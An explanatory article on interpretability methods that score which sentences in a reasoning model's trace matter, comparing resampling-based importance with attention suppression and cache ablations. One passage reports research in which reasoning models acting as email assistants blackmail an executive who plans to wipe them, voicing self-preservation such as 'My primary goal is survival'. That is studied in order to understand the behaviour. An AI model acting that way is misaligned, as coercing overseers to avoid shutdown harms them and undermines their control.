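# Comparing internal ablation effects with behavioural importance scores for sentences in a model's reasoning

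## Reasoning traces and two ways of asking which sentence mattered

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The reasoning trace is all the text between the question and the final answer. To understand why a model arrived at an answer, researchers need to know which sentences of the trace contributed to it, and there are two broad ways to find out. They can intervene inside the network to block its access to one sentence, then record what changes. Or they can leave the network unchanged, have it write something else at that point many times, and compare the resulting answers.

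Simply reading the trace is a poor substitute for either. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. Two steps of the trace begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest there may be an error. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. In the second, about 85 steps later, the model found a sign error in one point's coordinates, and that chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

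### How a model writes a trace

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model runs a calculation called a forward pass over all the text so far, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token v with logit z_v gets the probability exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

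Because the model samples each token, the same question yields a different trace each time. Much of the later work on sentence importance builds on or disputes *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). That study used a temperature of 0.6, which favours high-scoring tokens, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Traces still vary considerably with both settings.

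Nearly all of these models are transformers, and two parts of the transformer matter here. One is the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, a long vector of numbers that starts as a code for the token. Each layer of the network then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the current position into logits.

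The other part is attention, which moves information from one position to another. Each layer has a number of attention heads. A head computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and forms the weighted sum of the corresponding values,

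r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. After one more linear step the head adds the result to the stream of token i. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied most closely, a 14-billion-parameter network distilled from DeepSeek-R1, has 48 layers and 1,920 such heads. Within a forward pass attention is the only route by which an early sentence can affect a later token, so a researcher who blocks it has blocked the model's access to the sentence.

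The keys and values of a past token never change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the key-value cache, which holds an entry for every past token in every layer. Running the same tokens through the same model produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding. A researcher can therefore cut a trace after any sentence, give the text back to the model, and have it continue from that point. Removing a sentence's influence from inside the model is harder. A token in sentence 40 has already attended to sentence 13 by the time the model computes that token's entries in the deeper layers, so those entries may hold some of what sentence 13 contributed. Deleting sentence 13's own entries does not remove that information.

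### Why the sentence

A reasoning trace can be divided into tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match what a reader would call a reasoning step, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. In a plain-language post on the same work, Bogdan and Macar add that a sentence often states a single proposition. Bogdan and colleagues collected 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Sentences are usually numbered S_1 to S_M.

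They offer the sentence only as a reasonable starting point, and other researchers divide traces differently. Du and colleagues split at blank lines, which gave them hundreds of steps per trace, and sometimes more than a thousand, for a small model in its thinking mode. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the units. Scores from different papers therefore do not always apply to the same amount of text.

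One trace from Bogdan and colleagues serves as a running example. The model has to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. It first takes a shortcut, multiplying five base-16 digits by four bits each to get 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero does not count. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It carries out the conversion in sentences 14 to 33, getting 419,430, and works out in sentences 34 to 41 that this number needs 19 bits. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, meaning that the distribution of final answers changed most when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place.

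### Black-box and white-box measurement

That result comes from a black-box measurement, which uses the model's text but not its internals. The method, resampling, repeatedly cuts the trace before a given sentence and has the model continue from there to a final answer. Each continuation is called a rollout. A partial trace defines a distribution over possible continuations, and the rest of the original trace is one sample from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is not an adequate basis for claims about what caused an answer.

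A white-box measurement reads or alters a network's attention weights, residual streams or cached keys and values. An ablation removes or blocks one of these to see what changes. The most important ablation here is attention suppression, which stops all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. Other white-box interventions add something instead. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a small module trained to add a vector to the residual stream halfway up the network. The model's written response is held fixed because, according to the paper, sampled responses vary so much in wording and structure that it is hard to isolate an intervention's effect.

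Some methods don't fit clearly into either group. Wei and colleagues describe their method as black-box. It deletes a unit from the text without changing the model's internals, but it needs the model's probabilities for the tokens that follow. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimate the importance of each step from the logits of the possible answers at the end of that step, without any rollouts.

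Both kinds of measurement usually end in a comparison of two probability distributions, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Take invented numbers for the example above. Suppose that without sentence 13, 30 rollouts in 100 end in "19" and 70 in "20", and that with it 80 end in "19" and 20 in "20". Then

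D = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.20) ≈ −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583.

If the sentence had raised the share of "19" from 30 percent to only 35 percent, the divergence would have been about 0.0056. A shift one tenth as large gives a divergence about one hundredth as large, so a tiny divergence can reflect a noticeable shift in the answers. The order of the two distributions also matters, and swapping P and Q in the larger example gives 0.534. KL divergence also has no sign. Du and colleagues object that it does not show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that probability moving among irrelevant answers can inflate it.

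The same formula applies to next-token distributions, with the sum taken over the vocabulary instead of over final answers. The phrase "KL divergence between logits", common in papers, means the divergence between the distributions produced by applying softmax to those logits.

### Direct and total effects

A sentence can influence the answer along two paths:

- sentence → answer
- sentence → later sentences → answer

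The direct effect is the influence along the upper path, which skips the sentences in between. The total effect is all of the influence, including what passes through later sentences.

Wei and colleagues write this as a structural equation, y_t = F_t(x, y_1, …, y_(t−1), u), in which each unit of text y_t depends on the question x, all the units before it, and a random term u for token sampling. The final answer is the last unit, so a sentence can affect it both directly and through every later sentence that depends on it. Changing the sentence and rerunning all the later equations gives its total effect on the answer, while changing it and keeping the later sentences as they were gives its direct effect.

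The two ways of asking which sentence mattered give very different answers in the base-16 example. Sentence 13 contains only a proposal to try another method, and it presumably influences the answer almost entirely through the arithmetic that follows. Hiding it from the model just before the final answer, while leaving sentences 14 to 41 in place, would probably not change the answer, because the model could still read the decimal value and the conclusion "19 bits". But without sentence 13, the model might never have done that arithmetic.

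Bogdan and colleagues make the same distinction between their own measures, with resampling capturing the total effect of one sentence on another and attention suppression meant to capture the direct effect. Wei and colleagues treat these as questions at different levels. One can ask how the internal representation of one thought affects that of a later thought, how a step shifts the distribution over possible traces, or how the parts of one particular trace depend on each other. An answer at one level does not necessarily hold at another.

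### Should the two measures agree?

If the internal and behavioural measures both track the same causal importance, they should rank a trace's sentences in roughly the same order. The standard check is a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and ignores magnitudes. One might also expect the effects to be similar in size, so that a sentence that changes the answers a lot under resampling changes them about as much under ablation. This is a harder test, because two measures could rank every sentence identically even if one gave values a hundred times smaller.

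Neither kind of agreement is guaranteed if one measure captures a direct effect and the other a total effect. A planning sentence such as number 13 would then rank high on one list and low on the other, and a sentence that states a result might do the opposite. Agreement in size also requires both measures to use the same outcome. A divergence over final answers and a divergence averaged over the next tokens of later sentences measure different outcomes, so comparing their magnitudes means little.

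The people who developed the methods are fairly hopeful that the two agree in practice. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in slides also titled *Thought Branches*, list as a main takeaway that black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences. There is reason for more caution about the size of the effects. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting one step, with the rest of the trace left intact, had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases on whether the model could still reach the answer.

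The question is of interest largely because behavioural scores take so much compute. A hundred rollouts at each of 144 sentences makes about 14,400 rollouts for one trace. If each rollout is on average half the length of the original, the model must generate some 30 million tokens to analyse 4,208. Attention suppression over existing text needs only one forward pass per sentence, and a forward pass processes all the tokens of a text at once instead of one after another. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts per step and kept only the 81% of thinking-mode traces that had 600 steps or fewer, because longer ones took too much compute. An internal measure that reproduced the behavioural scores would make it practical to analyse long traces.

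But internal measures are easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two implementations of nominally the same ablation of single attention heads on a simple copying task. The effects they assigned to the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty implementation came from existing, unaudited code. Reading attention weights without intervening takes less computation than ablation, but *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a replication on legal reasoning, found only a weak correlation between those weights and causal importance.

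Ablation results can be hard to interpret even when the code is correct. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) rates head ablation as the strongest available method for establishing causes inside a network, but warns of distribution shift. Removing a head puts the network in a state it did not encounter in training, and some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar state. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attention suppression. They assume that the logits of a sentence's tokens capture its meaning, and that hiding a sentence does not make the model behave abnormally. Resampling is noisier but needs neither assumption, so they check the suppression results against it.

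## What the behavioural score measures

Bogdan and colleagues developed the resampling score by making two changes to a simpler score from earlier work. The simpler score missed some of the sentences that influence the course of a trace. All three versions use the KL divergence to compare two distributions of final answers, but they differ in how the model reaches those answers.

### The traces and the sentence types

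If a model solves a problem every time, replacing a sentence will rarely change the answer, so resampling only works where the answer is still open. To choose the problems for their 20 traces, Bogdan and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics questions, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence and analysed only the part of each trace before the answer had settled. They counted an answer as settled once more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

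They also had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types by what each one does in the reasoning. Four types make up about 82% of the sentences:

| Type | Share of sentences | Example from the base-16 trace |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7% | 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1% | Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits |
| Plan generation | 15.5% | Find the decimal value, then count its bits |
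| Uncertainty management | 14.0% | Is that always the case? |

The other four are problem setup, result consolidation, self-checking and stating the final answer. Uncertainty management includes backtracking, where the model expresses doubt about an earlier step and returns to it.

### Forced answers

The simplest way to measure a sentence's effect on the answer is to stop the model right after the sentence and make it answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this for every sentence in a trace. Each time, they cut the trace, appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, and collected 100 answers. The forced-answer importance of sentence i is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers the model gives when stopped just before the sentence and just after it.

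Active computation scored highest on this measure. This makes sense because a calculation adds a new number to the reasoning, which can immediately change the model's answer.

When a correct answer depends on a step that the model reliably writes, but only late in the trace, answers forced before that step will mostly be wrong. An early sentence that led the model toward that step therefore gets almost no credit.

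Forcing an answer at sentence 13, for example, removes the path through later sentences, because there are none. The result still differs from a direct effect measured in the finished trace, where the model also has access to the sentences after 13.

### Letting the model finish

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence S_i it compares two sets of 100 rollouts. In one set the model continues from the text before S_i, writes some other sentence T_i in its place, and carries on to a final answer A′:

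S_1, …, S_(i−1), T_i, …, T_N, A′

In the other set S_i stays, and the model writes everything after it anew, ending in an answer A. The resampling importance of the sentence is

D_KL[ p(A′) ‖ p(A) ].

Rollouts that keep S_i are the same as rollouts cut just before S_(i+1), so each set can be used to score two neighbouring sentences. The rollouts used to score S_i keep none of the original text after it. If two traces share their first 13 sentences and then diverge, sentence 13 therefore has the same true score in both, and the estimates can differ only because of sampling noise.

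The score compares S_i with whatever the model tends to write at that point. A score of zero may therefore mean that the sentence makes no difference to the answer, or that the model writes practically the same sentence every time, so both sets of rollouts are sampled under nearly the same conditions.

### Filtering out rewordings

Sentence 23 of the base-16 trace multiplies 6 by 65,536. Earlier sentences have already set up the sum and worked out 16⁴, so a new rollout from that point will probably contain the same multiplication in slightly different words. Bogdan and colleagues call this overdetermination, meaning that the context strongly constrains what the model can write next. We learn little from such rollouts about what would have happened without the sentence.

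Their remedy is to keep only the rollouts in which the replacement means something different. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, here of 384 numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v line up,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and equals 1 when they point the same way. Bogdan and colleagues count T_i as different from S_i, written T_i ≉ S_i, when their similarity is below 0.8. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is then

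D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ].

The filter can make a large difference. Take the invented numbers from earlier, where 80% of rollouts end in "19" with sentence 13 in place and 30% do so when a different sentence replaces it. The divergence was 0.583. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 replacements merely reword sentence 13, and that these also reach "19" 80% of the time. Without the filter, the share of "19" among all replacements is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, and

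D = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ −0.173 + 0.277 = 0.105.

The unfiltered score is less than a fifth of the filtered one, although the sentence matters just as much in both calculations.

If rewordings of a sentence lead to the same answers as the original, they bring the two distributions closer together and lower the unfiltered score. The score would therefore underestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate their importance.

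### Plans score high and arithmetic scores low

Plan generation and uncertainty management sentences have higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation sentences. Among the rarer types, problem setup scores moderately high, self-checking scores low, and sentences that state the final answer score lowest. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on the same ten questions with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model from a different family, and again found that planning and uncertainty management scored higher than computation and fact retrieval.

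Computation sentences score higher than planning sentences when the model is forced to answer immediately, but lower when it can finish its reasoning. The scores disagree because a forced answer reflects what the model has worked out so far, while resampling reflects what it will go on to work out. For example, the decision to convert a number to decimal produces no new number, but it largely determines the multiplications that follow. Each multiplication changes what the model could answer at that point, but the plan has already settled most of what the multiplication will contribute.

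The replacements fit this account. The model often changes the meaning when it rewrites a planning or uncertainty sentence, and does so less often for a computation or a problem setup. It usually replaces a computation with another computation, but replaces plans with sentences of many types.

The ranking of types may not carry over to other subjects. Bogdan and colleagues gave their second model the same ten mathematics questions as the first, so its results can't show how far the pattern extends beyond mathematics. The method is easy to adapt, and *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* applied it to legal reasoning, scoring a sentence by whether resampling it switched the verdict between guilty and innocent. The ranking might differ there, because a verdict may depend more on which facts the model mentions than on how it organises the analysis.

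### Sentence 13 in detail

In the base-16 trace, the model calculates "20 bits" in sentence 8 and repeats it as a conclusion in sentence 11. In sentence 12, it writes that it should check and that a leading zero might affect the count. Despite that hint, the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes the decimal conversion.

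Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13, along with how each rollout ended:

| What the model wrote instead | Final answer |
|---|---|
| The first digit is 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Try converting the number to decimal first | Right |
| Try converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
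| Try converting the number step by step | Right |

The first alternative contains the fact the answer depends on, the leading zero in 0110, but its rollout still ended in a wrong answer. Someone reading the five sentences would probably have picked it as the most promising, which is a reason to run the continuations instead of judging sentences by their content.

The second alternative contains the same proposal as sentence 13. A filter that works as intended should exclude it, because it doesn't show what happens without that proposal. Excluding it lowers the share of right answers from two in five to one in four, which makes sentence 13 look more important.

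A forced answer at sentence 13 misses all this, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. By then the model has worked out only one answer, 20, and a proposal to try another method doesn't give it a new one. The number 19 first appears as an answer in sentence 41, so a forced-answer score would presumably assign the importance to sentences around there. Sentence 13 didn't determine the final answer on its own, though. The model notices in sentences 42 to 45 that 19 conflicts with its earlier 20, redoes the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. All the rollouts end in the correct answer only after sentence 73.

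### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. These pairwise scores are useful for the comparison with attention suppression, which also yields a value for each pair of sentences. For a sentence S_i and some later sentence S* of the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues define

importance(S_i → S*) = P(S* appears | S_i kept) − P(S* appears | T_i ≉ S_i).

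A rollout counts as containing S* if its closest sentence has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to S*. Unlike the KL-based scores, this one has a sign. It is positive when S_i makes the later sentence more likely and negative when S_i makes that sentence less likely.

Another of the ten problems asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In sentence 12 of the incorrect trace, the model plans to count the 4s in the units place. This sentence raises the chance that the model later writes "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Sentence 39, where the model adds up all the 4s, lowers the chance of a later recheck by 0.22, presumably because a stated total makes the count look finished. That recheck, sentence 83, raises the chance of the final-answer sentence by 0.41.

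These are total effects, so the score doesn't show whether sentence 39 discourages the recheck directly or through some of the 43 sentences between them. The published pseudocode also differs slightly from the formula because it omits the filter on T_i and uses every rollout from the cut, including rewordings. Running it as written would dilute the values, for the reason given above.

### Ideas that come back

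The filter checks only the sentence at position i. In the base-16 problem, the model might write "Let me think about the conversion process" at position 13 and propose converting to decimal two sentences later. The filter would count that rollout as lacking the idea, even though the idea appears later and probably has the same effect as before. Whenever this happens, counterfactual importance is too low.

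Macar and colleagues dealt with this problem outside mathematics, in a scenario where a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some of the model's responses threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four publicly available reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They used another language model to sort the responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and computed the KL divergence over these classes instead of final answers.

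They introduced a measure called resilience, which counts how many times they have to intervene before an idea stays away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace at the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count, move to the matching sentence and resample from there.
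4. Stop when no sentence is close enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

They then computed a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, from rollouts in which the idea is absent from position i to the end:

D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across sentence types, so it did not show which kind of sentence drove the blackmail. Under the stricter counterfactual++ measure, planning sentences stood out, while sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues add that planning sentences and those identifying leverage over the executive score higher on both measures. They conclude that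 the self-preservation sentences are more likely to be rationalisations than causes.

Those low scores are easier to judge as changes in probability. For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, a shift of δ in the probability gives a divergence of about 2δ². Values of 0.001 to 0.003 would then mean shifts of about two to four percentage points, which supports the conclusion that these sentences have little effect, though not zero effect.

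Counterfactual++ importance conditions on text written after the replacement, which can introduce a bias that the simpler score avoids. In the base-16 problem, rollouts that never mention decimal conversion would include many in which the model soon settled for 20 bits and stopped, because a short continuation gives an idea few chances to return. Some of the wrong answers in that group would come from stopping early, but the score would attribute all of them to the missing idea. Resampling each time the idea returns should reduce this bias, since it redirects the rollouts in which the idea returns instead of discarding them.

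### Weak points of the estimate

Filtering leaves fewer rollouts to estimate from, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when few dissimilar replacements remain, for instance fewer than ten. If only eight of 100 rollouts pass the filter, a single rollout changes the share of an answer by 12.5 percentage points. The filter removes more rollouts for computations than for plans, because the model more often replaces a computation with one that means the same thing. The low scores for arithmetic therefore rest on fewer rollouts per sentence than the high scores for planning. Counterfactual++ importance probably has the same weakness with resilient ideas, which are by definition hard to remove.

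The scores also depend on the embedding model and the threshold. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. Even if the model mostly paraphrased itself, a median threshold would label half of the paraphrases as new ideas. Macar and colleagues also used the median, but with a different embedding model, so a sentence that counts as different in one study might not in the other. *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a small follow-up test, recomputed the scores using embeddings from the tokenizers of two DeepSeek models.

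A general-purpose embedding model may well place "16³ is 4096" and "16³ is 4069" above the similarity threshold because they look almost the same. The filter would then discard the rollouts in which the model got the calculation wrong, although these are needed to measure how much a correct calculation matters. This could account for some of the gap between computation and planning. Rerunning the filter with a rule that treats any change in a numerical result as a change in meaning could test this.

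The score can also be infinite, because the KL divergence divides by the probability of each answer with the sentence in place. If 5 of 100 rollouts without the sentence end in "18" and none do with it, that probability is estimated as zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the score then depends on the constant. With three possible answers, adding 1 to each count makes the "18" term about 0.10, while adding 0.01 makes it about 0.31. Zero counts are most likely for sentences that settle the answer, because nearly all the rollouts that keep such a sentence agree, and these sentences rank highest.

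The score also depends on the order of the two distributions. A sentence that takes the model from an even split between two answers to 99% for one of them scores 1.61, while a sentence that does the reverse scores 0.64. Both move the same amount of probability, but the score is higher for sentences that make the model more certain of an answer than for those that make it uncertain again.

Because KL divergence has no sign, the score can't show that sentence 13 made the correct answer more likely while the sentences just before it made that answer less likely. Bogdan and colleagues also plot the share of correct rollouts because it is more intuitive, and that plot shows both the fall and the rise. However, a change in accuracy misses any movement from one wrong answer to another.

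With only two possible outcomes that problem disappears. Macar and colleagues used a signed difference when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate:

effect = p(yes | text up to and including S_i) − p(yes | text before S_i).

To save computation, the résumé experiment used only one rollout per sentence, but it covered 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name and averaged the results over groups of sentences with similar meaning. For one résumé, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. For another, mentioning that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. But this measure doesn't filter out rewordings, so sentences that the model would almost always write at that point still show little effect.

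## What ablating a sentence measures

Ablating a sentence requires choosing how to disturb the model's access to it and where to measure the effect. Two papers could both report the effect of ablating sentence 13 in the base-16 trace, but one might hide the sentence and measure the effect on the next few tokens, while the other overwrites it and measures the effect on the final answer.

### Ways to disturb a sentence

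Attention suppression acts on the attention weights A_ij, which a head computes by giving each earlier token a score and applying softmax to the scores. Setting the scores of one sentence's tokens to minus infinity makes their weights exactly zero, and softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one.

The effect on a single head is easy to work out. Let a be the total weight that the head gives to the sentence, m_S the weighted average of the sentence's value vectors, and m_R the weighted average of all the others. Before suppression the head's output is

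r = a m_S + (1 − a) m_R,

and afterwards it is m_R, so the change is

a (m_R − m_S).

The change in a head's output is large only if the head gives the sentence a lot of weight and gets something from it that it doesn't get elsewhere. For example, sentences 33 and 60 of the base-16 trace both give the decimal value as 419,430, so if a head attends to both, hiding one of them may change its output very little. The formula covers one head whose other inputs stay the same, but across 48 layers the changes accumulate and interact.

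Deleting the sentence's entries from the key-value cache has the same effect on any token the model processes afterwards, since a token can't attend to entries that no longer exist. The only difference is in how positions are handled. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key and query vectors, so the software can either leave a gap where the sentence was or close it by rotating the later keys again. The choice seems to matter little. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap in three models, and accuracy on questions about earlier facts changed by −0.2 to +1.2 percentage points.

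A researcher can also keep the sentence's positions and overwrite their contents with zeros, an average over many texts, or activations from another text. Zeroing only the values leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the head's output changes by −a m_S instead of a (m_R − m_S). Zeroing only the keys doesn't hide the sentence, because a key of zeros produces a score of zero, and since exp(0) = 1, the token still receives some weight.

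Overwriting can also mislead the model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, where a model does worse because it has lost information it needed, from spoofing, where the new value misleads it by resembling some other input or clashing with everything else in the network. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on attention heads and other blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as another input's activations, and 33.0% as much as the average, so most of the damage from the usual replacements was due to spoofing.

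The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson used activations from a prompt that differed only in its names as a reference. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for averages and 0.907 for the best constant. If two ablations of the same component can disagree this much, an ablation and a behavioural score may disagree for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. The reference method is also hard to apply to reasoning traces, because it needs two texts that match at nearly every token, and alternative versions of a sentence rarely do.

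The last option is to delete the sentence from the text and have the model process the shortened version. This is a behavioural edit, since it doesn't touch the internals, but it makes a useful contrast. The model recomputes everything after the cut, so no stored trace of the sentence remains. But the later text may stop making sense. Sentence 14 of the base-16 trace begins "Let's try that approach", which has nothing to refer to once sentence 13 is deleted.

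*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) avoids some of this disruption by replacing a model's entire reasoning with the same number of padding tokens and then recomputing the decision. The paper uses padding because deleting the reasoning would mix the effect of losing its content with the effect of losing the structure around it. Padding keeps every position in place, though a long run of padding is itself unusual input.

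| Operation | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Attention suppression from the end of the sentence onwards | Every later token's access to the sentence | The wording of later sentences, and all positions |
| Deleting cache entries after the model has read the trace | Access for tokens processed from then on | What later tokens have already stored, and the wording |
| Overwriting activations | The original content of the overwritten vectors | Attention to those positions, plus whatever the new values convey |
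| Deleting the text | The sentence and everything computed from it | The wording of later sentences |

### What later tokens have already stored

The second row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the model has read the base-16 trace up to sentence 41, and a researcher then hides sentence 13 and lets it continue. Sentence 13 can still influence what comes next:

1. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and its position. Those of sentence 33 contain nothing from sentence 13.
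2. First-layer attention adds some of sentence 13's values to the residual streams of the tokens in sentence 33.
3. The second layer computes its keys and values from those streams, so they now depend on sentence 13. The same holds for every layer above.
4. The software stores all these keys and values in the cache.
5. When the model writes sentence 42, the new tokens can't attend to sentence 13, but they can attend to the stored states of sentence 33.

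*KVEraser* (2026) describes the general case of a text made up of a prefix, a span to erase and a suffix. The prefix's cache stays valid, but the suffix's cache is contaminated by the span. Exact erasure requires rerunning the model on the suffix without the span.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave models lists of facts followed by updates. In one example, the character Abe Sapien was created by Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then names Andrew Stanton as the creator. The question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records. Zhou and colleagues hid the outdated records and either left the later states as they were or recomputed them with the records hidden and all positions fixed. The table gives the percentage of 600 such questions that each model answered correctly.

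| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 88.2 | 85.8 | 97.0 |
| Records hidden, later states kept | 74.0 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Records hidden, later states recomputed | 32.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

Hiding the records without recomputing produced only 22% to 28% of the full drop, so this measurement alone would underestimate the records' importance by a factor of about four.

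*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI, reports an even larger gap. Li gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", and an order's status. Li then changed the status to "shipped" in the cache, replacing only the keys and values of the status itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, this produced −0.028 of the change in the decision that a fresh reading of the new status would have caused, or practically none. Recomputing everything after the status produced all of it. The stored conclusion was concentrated in a few later positions. In three models, transplanting the eight most influential ones carried over 74% to 79% of the change, while eight random ones carried over at most 3.5%. Many of the influential tokens were punctuation marks and line breaks.

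The same thing happens in reasoning traces. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, briefly summarise each block, and continue with the block hidden. The model computes a summary's cache entries while it can still see the block. When they recomputed those entries without the block, keeping the summary's wording the same, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by 15 percentage points. These models were trained to work with hidden blocks, so an ordinary reasoning model may store less information this way, or store it elsewhere.

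An ablation therefore has to recompute the states of all later tokens with the sentence hidden. Attention suppression does this if it covers every token after the sentence, in every layer and head, because the sentence's content then can't reach any later state. A narrower mask can let the content through. For example, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked attention from the final position of a prompt to one region of it, five layers at a time. Information from that region could still reach the final position in the other layers or through other tokens, and the paper warns that the measured effect depends on which layers the mask covers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise blocked one region of a text from attending to another and left all other attention intact. Such a mask can show whether a particular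 route matters, but a small effect doesn't show that the region it hides is unimportant.

Even a complete mask leaves the text of the later sentences unchanged, and the model generated that text with the ablated sentence in its context.

### Where to look for the effect

The most direct effect to measure is the change in the next-token distribution. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the ablation gives a value at every later token, so a single forward pass yields thousands of measurements. These values show how much the distribution changed, but not in which direction.

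The probability of the original text does have a direction. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) masks sentences one at a time and records the change in perplexity, which for n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) Σ_t ln p_t ),

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually appears. Perplexity rises when the original text becomes less likely. The method starts from the answer and finds the sentence whose removal raises the answer's perplexity most. It then looks for the sentence that matters most to that one, and so on back to the start. This yields a single chain of sentences, so it would probably miss part of the reasoning when an answer rests on two separate lines of argument.

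Probabilities can be a poor guide to what a model will write. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When they hid the first record, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one rose in all eight models, by 7 to 23 natural-log units. Yet six of the models gave fewer complete answers, because they left out the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing. The difference rose because the old answer became much less likely, and in seven models the new answer became less likely too.

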